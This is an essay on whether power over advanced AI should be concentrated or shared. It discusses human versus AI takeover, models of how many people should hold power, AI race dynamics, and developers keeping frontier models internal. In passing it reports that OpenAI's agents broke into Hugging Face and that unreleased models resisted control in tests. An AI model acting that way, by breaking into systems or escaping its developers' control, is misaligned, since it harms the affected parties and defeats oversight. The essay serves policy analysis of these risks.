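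Goodwill may also be too weak to protect people from a ruler's other wishes. Humans have long had secure power over chickens, most people wish animals no harm, and many love their pets. Yet they keep billions of chickens in crowded sheds because it makes eggs and meat cheaper. Herd attributes factory farming to material advantage, which abundance would remove. That is plausible for food, but a ruler who could have any object might still want things that only other people can give him, such as admiration, obedience or a society arranged to his taste. Herd accepts that a ruler's need for social approval is a further concern, though he thinks the easiest way to become popular is to give people what they want.

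A commenter on Herd's essay objects that ordinary evil consists of harming people for a small gain, and that few tyrants have needed to enjoy it. This fairly describes the Russian nobles. The objection gives some reason to expect that a ruler who had everything would commit fewer crimes, but little reason to trust him when other people's interests conflicted with his.

### A human ruler or an AI?

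Some people worry less about who controls a superintelligence than about it escaping human control. Forethought researcher Tom Davidson compares the two dangers in the organisation's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. He leans towards thinking that human takeover would be worse.

Davidson thinks AI systems will on average live up to human moral standards better than humans do. Evolution favored people who were selfish when they could get away with it, whereas developers try to reward models for being kind and honest. Developers can also watch models far more closely than any parent or police force can watch a person.

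Most people and most AI systems would never seize power, so the average values of each group matter less than the values of those who would. Suppose we could score everyone's values, with higher scores being better, and humans averaged 0 while AI systems averaged 1. People are fairly well understood, so most of their scores lie close to the average (a standard deviation of 1). An AI's values are much harder to predict (a standard deviation of 3). If scores follow a bell curve and only those below −1 would seize power, the humans who did so would average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.8. The AI systems that seized power would therefore be worse rulers than the humans who did, even though AI systems have better values on average.

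Davidson then gives reasons to doubt this calculation. Whether an AI seizes power may depend more on whether it accepts human control than on how good its goals are. Developers could fail to teach it to accept human control and still give it decent goals. A human who seizes power is likely to be narcissistic or ruthless, and may be vengeful or sadistic, traits Davidson considers less likely in an AI. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer catastrophic mistakes, although a human who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

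He acknowledges that future developers may train models mostly to finish tasks, with less attention to kindness, and that such models could fill the future with things nobody values. His praise of current models as humble and cooperative also looks less accurate since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The comparison is therefore very uncertain, but it is a reason not to assume that a future is safe just because a human controls it.

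### When nobody can remove the ruler

The people of Cambodia and China had not managed to vote out or overthrow their rulers. The Khmer Rouge lost power in January 1979 because Vietnam invaded, and China's leaders began to dismantle collective farming within a few years of Mao's death in old age.

AI could remove two limits on a ruler's power, his death and outside enemies, as well as the threat of strikes and revolts. AI systems that governed for him could keep following his values after he died, and Hadshar points out that a state that dominated the whole world would have no outside enemies.

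A dictator's death rarely ends the regime, but it can lead to a change in policy. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. Stalin's successors kept the one-party state, yet within weeks of his death they announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. An AI system that continued to apply Stalin's wishes would have kept those prisoners in the camps.

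Hadshar notes that a ruler whom nobody could overthrow might be less cruel in some ways. Autocrats censor and torture partly to stay in power, and such a ruler would no longer need to, though he might still do it from spite or fanaticism. Herd could fairly cite this in support of his view. But the same security would make a well-meaning ruler's errors permanent. Hadshar asks us to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy. Many Romans who were kind to their friends saw nothing wrong with slavery, and a kind Roman emperor with a superintelligence might have preserved it for ever.

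Suppose each new ruler has a 10% chance of being terrible, the top of Herd's range. Suppose also that good rulers last 30 years and that people remove terrible ones after 10. Over many centuries, people would spend about 4% of the time under a terrible ruler. If terrible rulers also lasted 30 years because nobody could remove them before they died, the figure would be 10%, but each generation could still hope to outlive its ruler. If the first ruler's position is permanent, there is a 10% chance that people live under a terrible ruler forever.

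There is also a 90% chance that they live under a good ruler forever, so entrenchment could preserve good rule too. But people can keep a good ruler by choosing him again, without making him impossible to remove, and they can get rid of a bad one only if they have kept the means to do it.

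## How many people should hold power, and whether safety requires few

Sharing power makes it easier to remove a bad ruler, but a larger group is also more likely to include someone who would misuse it, so it isn't obvious how many people should hold power. According to Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, the future would probably go best with between 10,000 and a million powerholders, meaning people whose values help decide how society's resources are used. That estimate considers only how good the future would be, not whether the arrangement would be fair.

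### Bodhisattvas, rivals and easygoers

Part of the estimate comes from a simple model that Forethought credits to the philosopher William MacAskill. In it, AI has made space travel cheap and humanity auctions off the galaxies. Most powerholders are "easygoers", who want a good life in the Milky Way and don't much care what happens far away. A few are "bodhisattvas", a Buddhist word that Forethought uses for people strongly motivated to pursue the correct values. They want to fill distant galaxies with flourishing beings. "Rivals" want those galaxies for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or empty, untouched space.

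Easygoers don't bid for distant galaxies, so bodhisattvas and rivals divide those galaxies between them. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, all equally rich, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value. If there are no rivals, one bodhisattva is enough to achieve all of it, and a second adds nothing. Having at least one bodhisattva matters most, and a small group probably has none.

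Forethought also considers "destroyers", any one of whom could reduce the value of the future to zero. A destroyer might trigger a physical process that wrecked the universe, or threaten to do so in order to extort concessions.

Forethought presents its results as curves. The formula and figures that follow are not its own, but a reconstruction from its assumptions. Suppose each of N powerholders is a bodhisattva with probability p, a rival with probability q and a destroyer with probability d, independently of the others. The chance that the group contains no destroyer is (1 − d)^N. The chance that it contains only easygoers is (1 − p − q − d)^N. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the chance that somebody wants the distant galaxies and nobody destroys them. In those cases the bodhisattvas' average share is p/(p + q), so the expected value is:

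p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − p − q − d)^N]

If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, the results are:

| Powerholders | No destroyers | One person in 100,000 is a destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 15,000 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.00002 |

A single ruler scores 0.0001 because he has only a one in 10,000 chance of being a bodhisattva. Without destroyers, adding people beyond about 100,000 makes the result more predictable but doesn't change the average. With destroyers, the best number of powerholders is about 15,000, and a million would almost certainly include someone who ruined everything.

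Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could do so much damage, because other powerholders would see the danger and could demand guarantees before letting anyone leave the solar system. If there is only a 10% chance that a destroyer could succeed, a million powerholders would score 0.45, compared with 0.49 for the best possible number. The case for limiting the number to 15,000 therefore depends almost entirely on whether one person could cause such destruction alone.

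### Goods that everyone wants a little

The model works only if few people want the distant galaxies. If one person in ten competed for them, the bodhisattvas would get about 0.1% of the galaxies on average, however many people held power. Forethought has another argument for spreading power, which doesn't depend on unusually good people.

A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming or to poverty in distant countries. Suppose everyone values a dollar spent on such a good m times as much as a dollar spent on themselves, where m is less than 1. If one person gives up a dollar, that person loses 1 and gains only m. If N people all agree to give up a dollar, each loses 1 and gains m × N, so the deal is worthwhile if N is at least 1/m.

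Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy and value a shared good a thousandth as much as their private projects. If they all agree to fund the shared good instead, each of them gets 1,000 times as much value as before. A dictator with the same values would spend everything on his private projects, because he would have nobody to make such an agreement with. Forethought guesses that people value the shared good somewhere between a millionth as much as their private projects and equally, so it expects more powerholders to help until there are about a million.

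The deal also needs a way to make people pay, since each person would rather keep the money and let the others contribute. In one of Forethought's examples, ten billion people who share $100 trillion spend nothing on the shared good if they can't coordinate, and $99 trillion if they can. Forethought looked for a voluntary contract that would solve this problem and didn't find a reliable one. If the contract requires every signature, one person can block it by refusing. If it requires only 90%, people are tempted to be among the 10% who don't sign. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely under governments that can tax, and opposes splitting the world into millions of independent territories.

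Spreading power can also reduce spending on shared goods if people's private wants are limited. Suppose there are 1,000 units of wealth, and nobody wants more than one unit for themselves. A dictator who cared even slightly about the shared good would keep one unit and spend the other 999 on it. If 500 people held the wealth, and each cared too little about the shared good to give up any of their own unit, they would keep 500 units and spend only 500 on it.

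People could also agree to pursue something bad. Forethought gives the example of excessive punishment of wrongdoers. Someone who values the good of their nation 100 times as much as the good of humanity would rather make a deal with a billion compatriots than with all ten billion people.

### Why the number is so uncertain

Forethought warns that its results are very sensitive to guesses. It estimates how common bodhisattvas are by multiplying the share of people with a strong enough commitment to doing good (0.1 to 50%), the share of those who would reflect in the right way (10 to 50%) and the share of those who start with the right intuitions (1 to 100%). This gives anywhere from one person in four to one in a million. If rivals are as common as bodhisattvas and one person in 100,000 is a destroyer, the best number of powerholders is about 45 when one person in ten is a bodhisattva, and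 about 91,000 when one in a million is. In both cases a single ruler does much worse than the best-sized group, and this result is more believable than any particular estimate of the best size.

Forethought uses "correct" values to mean those that the article's author would endorse after reflection. Its model also rests on the assumption that twice as much of a good thing is twice as good. Forethought thinks the case for diversity would probably be stronger if the correct values had diminishing returns instead. Someone who believes that many different ways of life are equally good would not accept a model that scores the future by how much of it one type of person controls.

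Forethought also assumes that powerholders differ from one another as much as people picked at random from the whole world. But people who seized power in a coup would probably have worked together and shared many opinions. If 10,000 powerholders belonged to 100 factions, with the same values within each faction, they would be no more diverse than 100 people. Without destroyers, their score would be 0.01 instead of 0.43.

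People's values also influence one another, and a powerholder's equals can challenge them as a lone ruler's yes-men would not. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from the first 10 to 100 powerholders. It sees some value in having up to 10,000, because one of them might hold a rare moral view that captures something the others missed.

A million people is about one in 8,000 of those alive today. If they held all the power, everyone else would have no say, yet this would score as high as a world democracy in the model. Forethought accepts that extreme concentration is unfair and that the people who seize power may be worse than average. It thinks counting these points would favour sharing power more widely, and its best guess for the ideal number is above the range it gives. It also concludes that preventing coups by small groups matters more than preventing milder concentration,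 such as rising wealth inequality. That is reasonable for comparing long-term futures, but it doesn't address citizens' objections to being ruled by the richest million.

### Fewer developers and fewer weapons

Many people who worry about AI safety fear near-term dangers, such as a developer losing control of its AI or a terrorist using AI to make a weapon. 80,000 Hours accepts that concentrated power might reduce these risks. A sole developer would have no competitor pressing it to neglect safety, and fewer people could misuse dangerous systems. If one country held all the power, great powers could not fight one another.

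Suppose four developers each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of an extremely powerful system. The chance that at least one does so is about 18.5%. With only one developer, equally careful, the risk would be 5%, and that developer could probably take more care.

Competition may also make each developer less careful. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first transformative AI, in which each team could go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, more teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) showed that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

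*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players' choices also depended on what their opponent had just done. A game can't reproduce the pressures on a real company, but the result suggests that even a cautious person may take risks when a competitor pulls ahead.

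Competition doesn't always lead to a race. The same review of models describes one by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share a risk of disaster. The firms race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. For a high risk to deter real developers, they would have to recognise it, and they disagree about how high the risk is.

### When anyone could build the weapon

The argument about weapons is harder to answer than the argument about racing. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the world could not safely let everyone have superintelligence. Advanced AI could make extremely destructive weapons cheap to design, and the cost of training an AI system with given abilities falls quickly as methods improve. Some of these weapons would be offence-dominant, meaning far easier to attack with than to defend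 against. For instance, a country that had prepared for one engineered pandemic might face two at once.

Deterrence would not keep the peace either. Two governments with nuclear weapons can deter each other because each would know who attacked it and each has a country to lose. If thousands of actors had the technology, some could hide, and some would not care whether they survived. The essay concludes that a central authority has to restrict the technology before it spreads, and that waiting makes enforcement more invasive and less effective. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the more actors can develop frontier AI, the harder it is for them to agree on a pause.

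Wider access to powerful AI could make a catastrophic attack more likely. Suppose one person in ten million would release a deadly virus if AI made it easy. The chance that at least one person would do it is about 0.01% if 1,000 people have the necessary system, but it is almost certain if 100 million do. Good defences could stop some attacks, but they would have to work against every kind of weapon that AI could invent.

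The essay expects the American and Chinese governments to take over the leading AI laboratories and jointly keep dangerous systems from everyone else. The public could still use AI that the authorities had checked, such as an AI medical researcher that refuses to design bioweapons. People would be at the mercy of two governments, but the essay suggests they might live very well even if only a few of those in charge were generous.

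A commenter replies that powerful people also have an urge to dominate others, and that this urge is often stronger than their generosity. In the commenter's view, ordinary people gained political influence when guns let a peasant kill a knight, and they will keep it only if they can still threaten the powerful. The essay uses North Korea to show that nuclear weapons let a weak state protect itself from a strong one. The commenter points out that North Koreans have no such weapon against their own government.

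The commenter has good reason to distrust the two governments, but the comparison with guns doesn't work for a virus. A peasant could aim a gun at the knight oppressing him, but a virus would kill his neighbours too, so a population could hardly use it to bargain with its rulers. One fanatic, however, could use it to kill millions. Ordinary people need some power over those who control dangerous AI, but they don't need the power to cause a catastrophe.

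### The contest to be the only one

A world with one careful AI developer might be safer than today's, but someone would first have to eliminate the competition. The prospect of a single winner could make the race between developers more dangerous, because coming second would be worth nothing.

Suppose two developers are racing, and one of them can be either careful or reckless. If it is careful, there is a 5% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, and it has a 40% chance of winning if there is no disaster. Being reckless raises those chances to 20% and 60%. If the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing, being careful is worth 38 on average and being reckless is worth 48. If the loser still gets 60, being careful is worth about 72 and being reckless about 67, so a large enough payoff for the loser makes being careful the better choice.

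The winner-takes-all contest also tends to favor reckless developers. In the example, a reckless developer beats a careful one 60% of the time if both survive. People who support a single developer because it would be free to be cautious may therefore end up with the one that was least cautious during the contest. Even if secure power later made its leaders kinder, they would already have made the most dangerous decisions.

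Governments face similar incentives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. Racing would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety. War would be impossible after one country had won the race completely, but a country that expected to lose for good would have a strong reason to attack its rival's data centres before that happened.

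Winning a race to superintelligence could also harm the winning country's own citizens. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that American control of a superintelligence would concentrate power so much that liberal democracy would be unlikely to survive, even if the technology worked as intended. A race would leave little time to design institutions that could prevent this.

A government could try to avoid the contest by merging the existing developers into one project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a partnership led by the United States and its allies that might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one. It acknowledges that this would concentrate power further and need strong oversight from Congress and the courts. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a central project without enough caution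 and security could damage national security more than leaving things as they are. Thieves would have only one target, and no other developer's caution could expose the project's mistakes.

Competitors can also agree to slow down without merging. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier" so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk expressed support. Support alone may not change much. In that paper's model of two firms, racing can continue even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities, so an agreement would need inspectors. But Armstrong and colleagues found that teams can become more reckless when they know more about one another's progress, so it would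 be better for inspectors to report whether a developer was keeping to the agreement than how far ahead it was.

### Models that the public never gets

AI companies already face a version of this choice. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her that both have models far more powerful than those they sell, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

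Withholding a model protects the public from anyone who would use it to attack a power station or design a virus, but it also leaves the developer with abilities that its customers, competitors and regulators lack. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A company could also use such a model to find weaknesses in software, plan its lobbying or build the next model.

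A private model that speeds up its developer's progress could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose a developer is three months ahead, and its private model then lets it progress twice as fast as its competitors. After a year it will be 15 months ahead, measured at their pace. Its competitors may have private models too, which would keep the companies close to one another but leave everyone else further behind.

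Developers can also lose control of a model they keep internal. The attack on Hugging Face came from unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Some of the people Mills spoke to would let the top companies keep frontier models internal. The companies could then offer the public products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. That would share some of the benefits, and it could be the right policy for a model that really can help a novice start a pandemic. But each company would decide which fields to serve and which customers to trust, and it would have a commercial reason to call a model too dangerous for its competitors to use. Somebody outside the company should be able to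 test that claim and see what the company is doing with the model in the meantime.

### Few who hold it, many who must agree

Safety is a much stronger reason to let few people use dangerous systems than to let few people decide how those systems are used. Many countries help oversee the smallpox virus, for example, even though few people have access to it. Giving every country a sample would have made the world more dangerous without making it more democratic. Instead, only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially keep the virus. The World Health Organization inspects both and reviews the research they propose, and its member states debate whether the laboratories should destroy their stocks.

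Suppose each person has a 5% chance of being willing to misuse a dangerous AI system. If one person controls it, the risk of misuse is 5%. If nine people can each use it alone, the risk rises to about 37%. But if the system works only when five of the nine agree, the risk falls to about 0.003%. Destroyers are so damaging in Forethought's model because each can act alone. Requiring agreement removes that ability, and under that rule adding people makes the system safer.

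An AI company or public project could keep its model on its own secure computers but need outside approval to use the model for cyberattacks, weapons or political persuasion, or to train a more powerful one. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. It also recommends checking models for hidden loyalties. These checks could reveal that an executive had secretly trained a model to obey him, or that a model had dangerous goals of its own, so they reduce the risk of takeover by a person or by an AI.

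Shared control is slower, which could matter during a cyberattack, so the rules might let the developer defend people immediately and justify its actions afterwards. The approvals would also need technical enforcement, because a developer that could copy the model to another data centre could ignore them. The figure of 0.003% holds only if the nine people decide independently. If one president appointed all of them and could dismiss them at will, the risk would be close to that of letting the president decide alone.
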